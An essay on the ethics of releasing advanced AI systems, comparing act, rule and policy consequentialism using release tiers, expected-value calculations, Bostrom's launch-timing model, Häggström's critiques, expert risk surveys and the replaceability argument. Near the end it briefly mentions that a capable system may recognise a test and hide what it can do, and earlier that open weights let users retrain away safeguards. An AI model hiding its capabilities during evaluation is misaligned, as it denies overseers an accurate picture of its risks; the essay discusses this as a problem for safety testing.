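# Whether to release an advanced AI system: act, rule and policy consequentialism under a constraint of justice

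## What it means to release an AI system, and what ethics can judge about it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide, for each new system, who outside the company may use it and on what terms. This is an ethical decision because a system can benefit some people and harm others, and hardly any of them take part in the decision. One approach is consequentialism, the family of ethical theories on which rightness depends only on outcomes. A consequentialist can compare the outcomes of one company's choice, of a rule that every company accepts, or of a policy that everybody knows about, and may reach different verdicts depending on which of these they compare. Some philosophers also require a policy to pass a test of justice before anyone compares outcomes.

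### Degrees of release

Release means making an AI system available outside the team that built it, whether to a few approved users, the whole public or some group in between. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects the common framing of "open versus closed" as a false dichotomy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access among systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list seven, from models that no outsider can query to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and reuse.

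Four steps keep most of the ethically relevant differences. The largest concerns the weights, the numerical parameters a model uses to turn an input into an output. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, every use passes through the developer, but anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer.

| Degree | Who can use the system | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer reverse it? |
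|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | In principle, all use | Nothing has left the company |
| Vetted access | Users whom the developer or an authority has approved | Accounts and activity, if the system stays on the developer's servers | Yes on those servers; not reliably once users hold copies |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface | Accounts and activity | Yes: the developer can block users, repair the model or withdraw it |
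| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run the model | Almost nothing | No |

Vetted access covers two different arrangements. If approved users send requests to the developer's servers, the developer can enforce its conditions, watch for abuse and cut people off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits this idea, "structured access", to Shevlane. If approved users download the weights, the developer has much less control. Solaiman points out that it cannot fully monitor whether they share a screen, lend a password or send the files on, but still counts gating as a useful barrier. In 2022, Stability AI began with a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later. It also matters who vets users. In the schemes that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews, the developer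 does; the paper's own proposal gives the job to regulating bodies and sorts users by purpose.

A developer that gives the public access to its model through an interface can still correct mistakes. Safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs sometimes fail, and attackers can get around them just by sending queries. But a company that hosts its own model can roll out a fix to every user at once. It can also withdraw the model, which stops further use but does not undo what users have already done.

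Publishing the weights ends that control. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Websites that host the model can remove it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but nobody can retrieve the copies on private machines.

A system's place on the release scale is only a rough guide to who can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release (whether a component is available, and to whom) from access (what people need in order to use it). A closed chatbot with a simple interface may give more people, including malicious ones, access to a capability than a downloadable model that needs many specialised chips. A developer can also lose control of a model if its weights are stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this, but they cite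 research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Developers can also move along the scale in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while its staff and outside partners studied it. A developer that starts with narrow access can widen it later, but no longer has that option for a model once it publishes the weights.

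Keeping a system inside the company also has consequences, which are easy to overlook because the people who would have benefited may never learn of it. Solaiman lists a group's lost opportunities among the possible harms, and treats concentration of power as one of the most prominent arguments for giving access, because the few organisations that can afford to build these systems also gain influence over the direction of the field. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so Bengio and colleagues argue that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk exclusion from AI's benefits. For example, these communities could not adapt a model to an under-resourced minority language. Withholding may still be right, but a fair comparison has to estimate its value, whether positive or negative, in the same way as the value of a release.

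### Consequences and expected value

On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, a consequentialist holds that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Nobody who decides on a release knows the consequences in advance, however, so the usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives a small example. An act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3. Its expected value is

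0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−3) = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

If the only alternative is worth 0, the calculation favours the act, even though it will more likely than not turn out badly.

Consequentialists disagree about whether expected or actual consequences determine what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences decide, Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly; if expected consequences decide, she did nothing wrong. Hooker mentions three possible sources for the probabilities that expected value requires: what the agent believes, what people around the agent believe, and what the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not anyone has understood it. The choice matters greatly for a developer that has talked itself into confidence, because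 on the evidence-based reading, sincere optimism does not justify a release if the test results contradicted it.

Consequentialists also disagree about what is valuable. Classic utilitarians add up everyone's well-being and count nothing else. Others give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, or treat fairness and respect for rights as good in themselves. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, add that reasonable people may differ on how much weight to give the distant future. The breadth of the value theory matters for the question of justice, because a consequentialist with a broad theory can already count an unfair spread of risk as a bad consequence.

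### The act, the rule and the public policy

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has better (expected) consequences. Suppose a shortcut across a college lawn saves each walker a minute, and the grass recovers from twenty crossings a day but dies at two hundred. One person who crosses at dawn saves a minute and does no lasting harm, so the act is right. But a thousand others can reason the same way, and if they all cross, the grass will be dead by the end of term.

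Kagan (2011) describes the general structure, in which the results are bad if enough people perform the act, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses the same problem, with examples that include consumer choice and climate change. One person's act may still matter in expectation. If one particular crossing kills the grass, each walker on a busy day has a small chance of making that crossing, and a correct calculation of expected value would include that chance. By that calculation, a walker at dawn would still do nothing wrong if nobody else was going to cross.

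Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. If everyone were permitted to cross the lawn at will, the grass would die. A rule to keep to the path except in an emergency saves the lawn and adds only a few minutes to everyone's walk, so a rule consequentialist tells even the dawn walker to go round. This test differs from asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the species would die out if everybody declined to have children, but this does not show that declining is wrong. A general permission to decline does no damage, because enough people want children. Likewise, if the shortcut led only to a boiler house, the college could let everyone cross without harming the grass, because few people would want to.

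Publicity can change the result again. Suppose each walker privately accepts the rule "cross only when late" and assumes other people are stricter. A few cross each day and the lawn survives. If the college then posts the rule on the gate, people learn they can count on the shortcut and set out later, so more of them cross and the grass dies. Some rule consequentialists therefore judge a rule by the effects of its public acceptance. Hooker borrows a phrase for this from the political philosopher John Rawls: "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects".

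Card and Smith use "policy" for a rule that specifies, for every state of the world, which action to take or with what probability to take it. Evaluating a release at the policy level means judging it as an instance of a policy that others in similar situations could also follow. If the policy is public, the evaluation includes the effects of people knowing about it. General adoption means supposing that every developer in a similar situation follows the policy. One laboratory's publication of a model's weights may seem harmless by itself, but under general adoption every laboratory with a comparable model publishes too. The level of evaluation can therefore change the answer, though critics find it odd to condemn a harmless act for the effects of other people's acts.

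### What makes a choice right, and how to make it

A criterion of rightness states what makes a choice right, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not calculate forces before a shot. Similarly, the test of an investment is its total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund rather than try to pick winning stocks.

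According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists reject case-by-case calculation as an everyday way to make decisions. People often do not know all their options, the possible results, or how good or likely those results are, and finding out can take more time and effort than the answer is worth. They make mistakes when they are in a hurry, and they tend to underestimate the harm to others from choices that benefit themselves. Trust would also collapse if everyone knew that other people broke promises whenever their private calculations favoured it. The worry about bias applies with some force to a company estimating the dangers of a product it wants to sell.

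An act consequentialist can tell a developer to follow fixed rules, such as never publishing weights before outside testers have finished. But act and rule consequentialists disagree when breaking the rule would have the best outcome. Suppose the testers are late, the model is in fact harmless, and people will die if its release is delayed by a month. If publishing at once has higher expected value, the act consequentialist has to say that the developer who waited acted wrongly, even though following the rule was the right procedure. The rule consequentialist would say that waiting was right if the best code of rules required it. Hooker thinks such a code would include a rule to prevent disasters that overrides the others.

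Companies already write procedures of this general kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A framework may guide a release without settling what would make that release right.

### A constraint and a heavy weight

Philosophers often introduce constraints with a case called Transplant. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth person, in hospital for routine tests, and distributing the organs. If only the number of deaths matters, the surgeon should operate. One way to avoid this conclusion is to count a killing as, say, ten times as bad as a death. The surgeon then must not kill one person to save five, but should still do so to save eleven. A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite weight given to killing.

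A constraint works at an earlier stage. Card and Smith describe it formally as a restriction on the set of actions or policies from which one may choose, whereas a weight is a term inside the sum. For policies with some benefit and some degree of injustice, the two methods are:

- Weight: choose the policy with the highest value of benefit − w × injustice, where w is how heavily injustice counts.
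- Constraint: discard every policy that fails the test of justice, then choose the one with the highest benefit among those that remain.

Suppose policy A brings benefits of 100 and one unit of injustice, while policy B brings benefits of 60 and no injustice. If each unit of injustice has a weight of w = 50, A scores 50 and B scores 60, so B ranks higher. If A's benefits rise to 200, A scores 150 and ranks higher. The constraint rules out A whatever its benefits.

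Some consequentialists take a position in between and rank violations of rights as worse than every other kind of loss. On this view, no amount of happiness justifies violating a right, but one may still violate a right to prevent more violations elsewhere, which a strict constraint forbids.

Constraints have their own difficulties. Their defenders have to explain why these restrictions apply and no others do, and have to accept a worse outcome in some cases. If every available policy fails the test, a constraint gives no guidance, while a weight still ranks the options. If w is so high that no available benefit could outweigh it, the two methods may always choose the same policy, in which case it is unclear what the constraint adds.

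The philosopher James Moor proposed a constraint of this kind under the name just consequentialism, in which we first exclude unjust policies and then choose among the rest by their consequences. Does such a constraint change which releases of an advanced AI system are acceptable, or would a full count of the consequences give the same answer?

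## Judging one release by its expected consequences

An act consequentialist compares one developer's options at one moment: withholding the model, vetted access, public access or open weights. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected value is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the developer chooses that option, and V(o) is the outcome's value. Rivals' actual reactions to the release belong in the sum, because they are consequences of it. What would happen if every developer chose the same way does not.

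Much of the debate about advanced AI concerns a single term, so it helps to write that term separately:

EV(a) = B(a) − H(a) − p(a) × L.

Here B(a) stands for the expected benefits, H(a) for ordinary harms such as fraud, p(a) for the probability that the option leads to a catastrophe, and L for the loss if it does. Suppose that a new model speeds up medical research, and count only lives. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

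| Option | Expected lives saved, less ordinary harms | Probability of killing all 8 billion people | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | 2,000 | 1 in 10 million | 800 | +1,200 |
| Public access | 5,000 | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 | +1,000 |
| Open weights | 6,000 | 10 in 10 million | 8,000 | −2,000 |

Vetted access has the best expected consequences. But if every probability in the table is ten times too high, open weights is the best option, at +5,200, and if they are all ten times too low, withholding is better than any kind of release. No test of a model can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, so the best choice in this example depends on probabilities that nobody can measure.

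Some of the other inputs are easier to estimate. A developer can count users, run trials to measure how much time the model saves them, and test how often its safeguards fail. Records of past fraud and cyberattacks give a rough basis for H. The benefit of an undiscovered drug is a guess, though perhaps an informed one. The probability of catastrophe is a worse guess, because AI has never caused human extinction and so there is no past frequency to base it on. L depends partly on how many people are alive, which demographers know, and partly on whether people who might be born in a thousand years should count too, which is a moral question.

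### The taxi, the bridge and GPT-5

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this kind of reasoning to OpenAI's then-upcoming release of its model GPT-5. He starts with an example in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, a canal bridge has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

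The numbers support the passenger. If everyone in the car has 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death shortens each person's expected life by about 146 days, in exchange for five minutes.

Häggström lists three differences between the driver and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The taxi passenger knows the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model. The possible benefits and losses are both far larger with AI. And the driver, unlike Altman, asks for the consent of the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. On an expected-value view, the larger stakes don't obviously do this, because multiplying both the benefits and the possible losses by a billion doesn't change which outweighs the other.

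His own figures illustrate the point. Suppose GPT-5 has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. Then

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But at 40 remaining years per person, the same risk costs the average human being about 21 minutes of expected life. That sounds like a price many people would pay for a useful technology. Both descriptions are correct, and an act consequentialist has to treat them as the same loss. Whether the release is worth it depends on the benefits, which Häggström does not estimate.

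### Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses

Häggström thinks the figure of 8,000 deaths deserves very serious weight, but he is unwilling to declare a release wrong on that basis alone, because the calculation comes close to Pascal's Wager. In the Wager, a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every earthly burden of living as a believer. Decision theorists still disagree about whether it is legitimate to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes in this way.

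An estimate of risk may itself be wrong. If an expert calculates a risk of one in a million, the chance that the expert has made a mistake is probably much greater than that, so the real risk depends mostly on how likely disaster is if the calculation is wrong. Häggström's historical example is the Manhattan Project. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 similarly concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed more research. The test went ahead and OpenAI released GPT-4, and neither led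 to disaster. But if expected consequences determine what is right, this does not show that either decision was justified.

The other difficulty remains even if the probability is exactly right. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If they count, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Bostrom's larger estimates include people living in other galaxies or as computer simulations, and with them even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Nobody could live by such a calculation. Häggström points out that even crossing a street probably has a greater chance than 10⁻³⁰ of setting off a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start the First World War.

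Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold seems hard to justify, because so much then depends on a small difference in probability. If the threshold is just above one in a million, a developer may disregard a one-in-a-million risk that carries 8,000 expected deaths, but must count a slightly larger risk in full.

The puzzle may not matter for Häggström's main argument, though. He puts the current risk from AI "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", and a 10% chance of disaster is an ordinary gamble, so Pascal's Wager has no bearing on it.

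### The Faust parameter

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%, because many other things threaten humanity even if nobody builds advanced AI, and AI might save us from them. At the present world population, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

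Häggström doesn't give an exact figure of his own, but he says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below what he thinks the current risk is. He also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time, because the risks of successive models accumulate.

A Faust parameter looks like a matter of temperament, but an act consequentialist can derive one. Let extinction have a value of 0, the future without advanced AI a value of S, and the future in which AI goes well a value of G. Going ahead with a probability p of extinction has an expected value of (1 − p) × G, which exceeds S if

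p < 1 − S/G.

If S/G is 0.98, the limit is 2%. On this reading, someone with Aaronson's parameter must think that a future with successful AI is only about 2% better than a future without it, counting the other dangers in the future without AI. Someone who expects far more from AI should accept far more risk, and Bostrom reaches a startlingly high limit by this reasoning.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

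In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. He uses "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without a sharp distinction. The working paper concerns only people alive now. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one that also counts everyone who might exist later. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

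Bostrom compares developing AI to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die before long without it. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

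His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97.1%. This is the same formula as for the Faust parameter, with S = 40 and G = 1,400. The limit depends heavily on the promise of radical life extension: if a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, it would fall to 33.3%.

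### How long to wait

A patient may also postpone an operation in the hope of a better surgeon, and a developer may delay a launch to do more safety work. Bostrom's timing model has five variables:

- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction by which safety work reduces that probability each year.
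- t is the delay in years.

After a delay of t years, the probability of catastrophe is P(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ. The expected number of remaining years of life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live during the delay. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Finding the t that maximises E(t) gives a stopping rule: wait as long as

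P(t) > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g).

The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column from the stopping rule.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69.3% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
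| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every year. The first year of delay removes ten percentage points of risk, while about 2.5% of people die, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 2.6 years the risk is down to 3.4%. Another year of delay would remove only 1.7 points, and as many people would die as in the first, so it is time to launch.

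If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% of its current value each year, the first year of delay lowers it by half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for the people who die waiting. In this model, the best choice is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of human extinction. Slow safety progress is therefore a reason to hurry, because waiting barely reduces the risk while people now alive keep dying. Many readers will find this conclusion perverse.

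These results assume that a year of life is equally valuable whenever it comes and however many others a person has had. Bostrom varies both assumptions. He tries a 3% yearly discount on future life, then adds the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and then supposes that extra years matter less to people who already have many. With an initial risk of 50%, the recommended delays are:

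| How the model values life | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If safety work is fast, the recommended delay is between three and four years, and assumptions about the value of life hardly affect it. If safety work is slow, the delay ranges from zero to 29 years depending on those assumptions, which no experiment can test. Bostrom regards the general pattern as robust. It is robust for fast progress, but the results for slow progress, in the first column, don't seem to follow much of a pattern.

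### Fast to the capability, then a pause

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers can learn more from a dangerous system once they have access to it. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, the system does not yet exist, so researchers study its weaker predecessors. In Phase 2, the system exists but the developer has not deployed it, so researchers can test it and use its abilities to help with safety research. He expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns.

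In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the system already exists and risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months), 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. The recommendation of a short pause therefore follows quite directly from the assumption that fast progress will be short-lived. That assumption is plausible, but Bostrom offers it as a scenario and has no data from a real system to support it.

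If developers can also shorten Phase 1, they often should. In a scenario where the system would normally take five years to build and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

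How much a pause helps depends on what the laboratory does during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops for some months and then resumes its previous path. An extra month makes everything the laboratory develops later safer, because it knows more about safety by then, but it also prolongs exposure to existing hazards. If the laboratory learns nothing during the pause, the extra month only adds exposure. Using a larger share of its computing power for safety makes waiting more worthwhile, provided that this contributes to learning.

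Testing can also improve the decision. In another version of Bostrom's model, the developer does not know how dangerous the system is, runs tests at intervals, and launches or waits according to the results. This raises the expected value in all eight scenarios, though not always by reducing the risk. In one scenario, tests double the average wait from 1.5 to about 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. An act consequentialist would accept the second result as readily as the first, because fewer people die during the shorter wait.

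Bostrom adds that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the recommended delay. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

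### Counting future generations

The results can change completely if people who do not exist yet also count. In the person-affecting model, delay is harmful because the 2.5% of the population who die in a year lose their chance of a much longer life. But humanity survives these deaths because others are born, so from the impersonal perspective, the main drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

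Suppose the aim is to maximise the probability that humanity survives in the long run, and that a successful launch ends all other risks of extinction. Let n be the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. The rule is then to wait as long as

P(t) > n / (n + r).

If n is 0.1% and an initial risk of 20% falls by 10% a year, the recommended delay is 29 years, compared with 8.1 months in the person-affecting model. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the recommendation changes from launching now to waiting 170 years.

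The reversal depends on the background risk. If n is 1%, the first delay shrinks to about eight years and the second to about three months. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* also concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to all other dangers, and to raise it otherwise. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, likewise weighs the risk of a launch against the risks that build up while waiting, and is surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

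So an act consequentialist who counts future people need not wait indefinitely. But counting them lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6% to about 0.9%, with 10% yearly progress and a background risk of 0.1%. Counting future lives is a reason for caution only if those lives would be good on the whole.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström responded to Bostrom in an essay, *Full speed ahead!* He is astonished that Bostrom leaves out future people, because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving the impersonal analysis for later. Häggström thinks postponing it makes it too easy to publish reckless-sounding conclusions and then disown them as a mere exercise, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first.

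Part of this is a complaint about Bostrom's priorities, which doesn't show that his paper is mistaken, even if it is irresponsible. But the substantive part creates some difficulty for Häggström's own earlier argument. In 2025 he called future generations an "impractical detour", arguing that the death of everyone now alive is reason enough to act. Bostrom's model suggests that it may not be. If only present people count, and AI offers them a good enough chance of living for centuries, then a substantial risk to all of them can still be worth taking on average. To reject that conclusion, one has to deny the benefits, count someone or something else, or stop maximising the average.

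Häggström considers what people want, whereas Bostrom measures their well-being. Most people also have preferences about their children, later generations and the world in general. Häggström predicts that an average person, if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would give an answer well below 1%. He has no survey to support this, and answers to such an unfamiliar question might not be very stable. Still, the objection to Bostrom's model is fair, and consequentialists can accept it without giving up their theory. They would replace the values in the sum with ones that reflect people's preferences, and the acceptable risk would presumably be much lower.

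A defender of Bostrom could answer that people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström regards this answer as paternalism. He does not object to all paternalism, but he objects to trying to give people longer lives by accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

### Who dies and who gains

Another objection, raised in the online discussion of the paper, concerns how the model treats unequal outcomes. Bostrom writes in a footnote that one could take the probability of doom to be the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that the simple model then assigns the same expected value to two very different scenarios. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years of life. In the second, 97% of people are certain to die and the remaining 3% get 1,400 years.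 Most people would find the second scenario monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, because the survivors could rebuild.

He answered that the simple model was only meant to show when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models include more of what matters. He also noted that people who care about equality may object to very unequal results even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. He suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if both score the same on every measure of consequences.

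The critic replied that the more complicated models still imply that one should launch at high levels of risk, so the same comparison applies to them with a smaller number. This seems right, since in the version with discounting and diminishing value, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year leads to a launch at a risk of 20.6%. The suggested distinction between killing people and allowing progress may well be correct, but a pure act consequentialist can't use it, because on that view acts with equally good outcomes are equally good.

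A related objection is that the calculations assume everybody gets the longer life. Suppose only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years, and the others still have 40 if the launch succeeds. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years. With a 70% risk of extinction, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 52.8, so launching is better under the simple model. But for nine people in ten, life expectancy falls from 40 years to 12. Bostrom places most questions about who benefits outside the scope of his paper. A consequentialist can address this by giving more weight to the worst off or by treating inequality as bad in itself, but must decide how much weight to give these concerns, which the expected-value formula doesn't determine.

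### What experts currently believe

Even with the values settled, the developer needs probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the probabilities of 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants gave anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds.

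The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability above 10% of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as usual. AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, ranked highest at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Competition between developers and between states followed at 16.6%. With practical mitigations, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, and all 24 above 5%.

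These numbers are high, but they are not estimates of p in the formula for a release. "Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Even a million deaths would be a tiny fraction of the deaths in an extinction. Because financial damage can qualify on its own, the 21.5% does not imply a minimum number of expected deaths. The figures also describe AI as a whole, while a developer needs to know how much its own release would add to the risk. Some of the risks overlap, so the figures should not be added up.

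Saeri and colleagues describe their results as averages of what the panel believes, not observed frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. For extinction, they cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the risk from AI at roughly 3% this century, far below Häggström's double-digit estimate and slightly above Aaronson's limit of 2%.

### When the probabilities are contested

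Suppose two board members share Bostrom's values and agree that safety work can halve the risk every year. One thinks the initial risk is 1% and wants to launch now. The other thinks it is 20% and wants to wait 2.6 years. Checking each other's arithmetic won't resolve their disagreement, because the probabilities are inputs to the formula.

It might help to ask which estimate the evidence supports, whatever the board members believe. At most one of them would then be right, but the developer would still have to find out which. Averaging their estimates gives a definite answer, here 10.5%, which would mean waiting about 1.6 years under Bostrom's stopping rule. But the average depends on whom the developer asks. Excluding people who work on AI safety, or people who work for AI companies, would probably change it, and calculating expected value does not settle whom to include.

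More testing would be the natural way to settle the question. Bostrom's model shows how it can help, but also how weak a test may be. In the model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, so it passes four times out of five. Häggström is more pessimistic, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet after release, and a capable system may recognise a test and hide what it can do. If that happens, the developer learns very little about the risk from the results, and each board member can reasonably keep their original estimate.

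Häggström's solution is to put the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy. This would guard against a company's bias in favour of its own product, but it does not follow from the expected-value formula, which compares withholding and release on equal terms. An act consequentialist could still adopt it as a decision procedure. The developer would then need to know how strong the proof must be and who has to find it convincing, and people who disagree about the risk are likely to disagree about those points too.

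## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

If a developer withholds a dangerous model, a rival may release something similar a few months later, and an expected-value comparison has to take this into account. A company can therefore admit that its model is dangerous and still argue for releasing it. This is the replaceability argument:

1. What matters about a release is the difference it makes, compared with what would happen if the developer withheld the model.
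2. If the developer withholds it, a rival will soon release something comparable.
3. So withholding prevents little harm, and it gives up the benefits of release.
4. So the release is permissible.

Act consequentialists accept the first premise. Whether the conclusion follows depends mostly on what rivals would do and on how much good or harm a few months' delay would do.

### Glover's weapons scientist

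The classic discussion of this argument is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of its examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer too, so the same excuse would cover almost any wrongdoing. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the argument very hard to refute.

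Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's dinner, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry again. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts for a hundredth of it.

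This helps with some harms from AI. If ten companies' models each make fraud slightly more common, none of them can dismiss its share as too small to notice. But it doesn't help much against replaceability. If one company has already published weights that can help design a weapon, a second company's weights may add nothing. The second release is more like a vote for a candidate who would win anyway, which Glover accepts makes no difference apart from its side effects.

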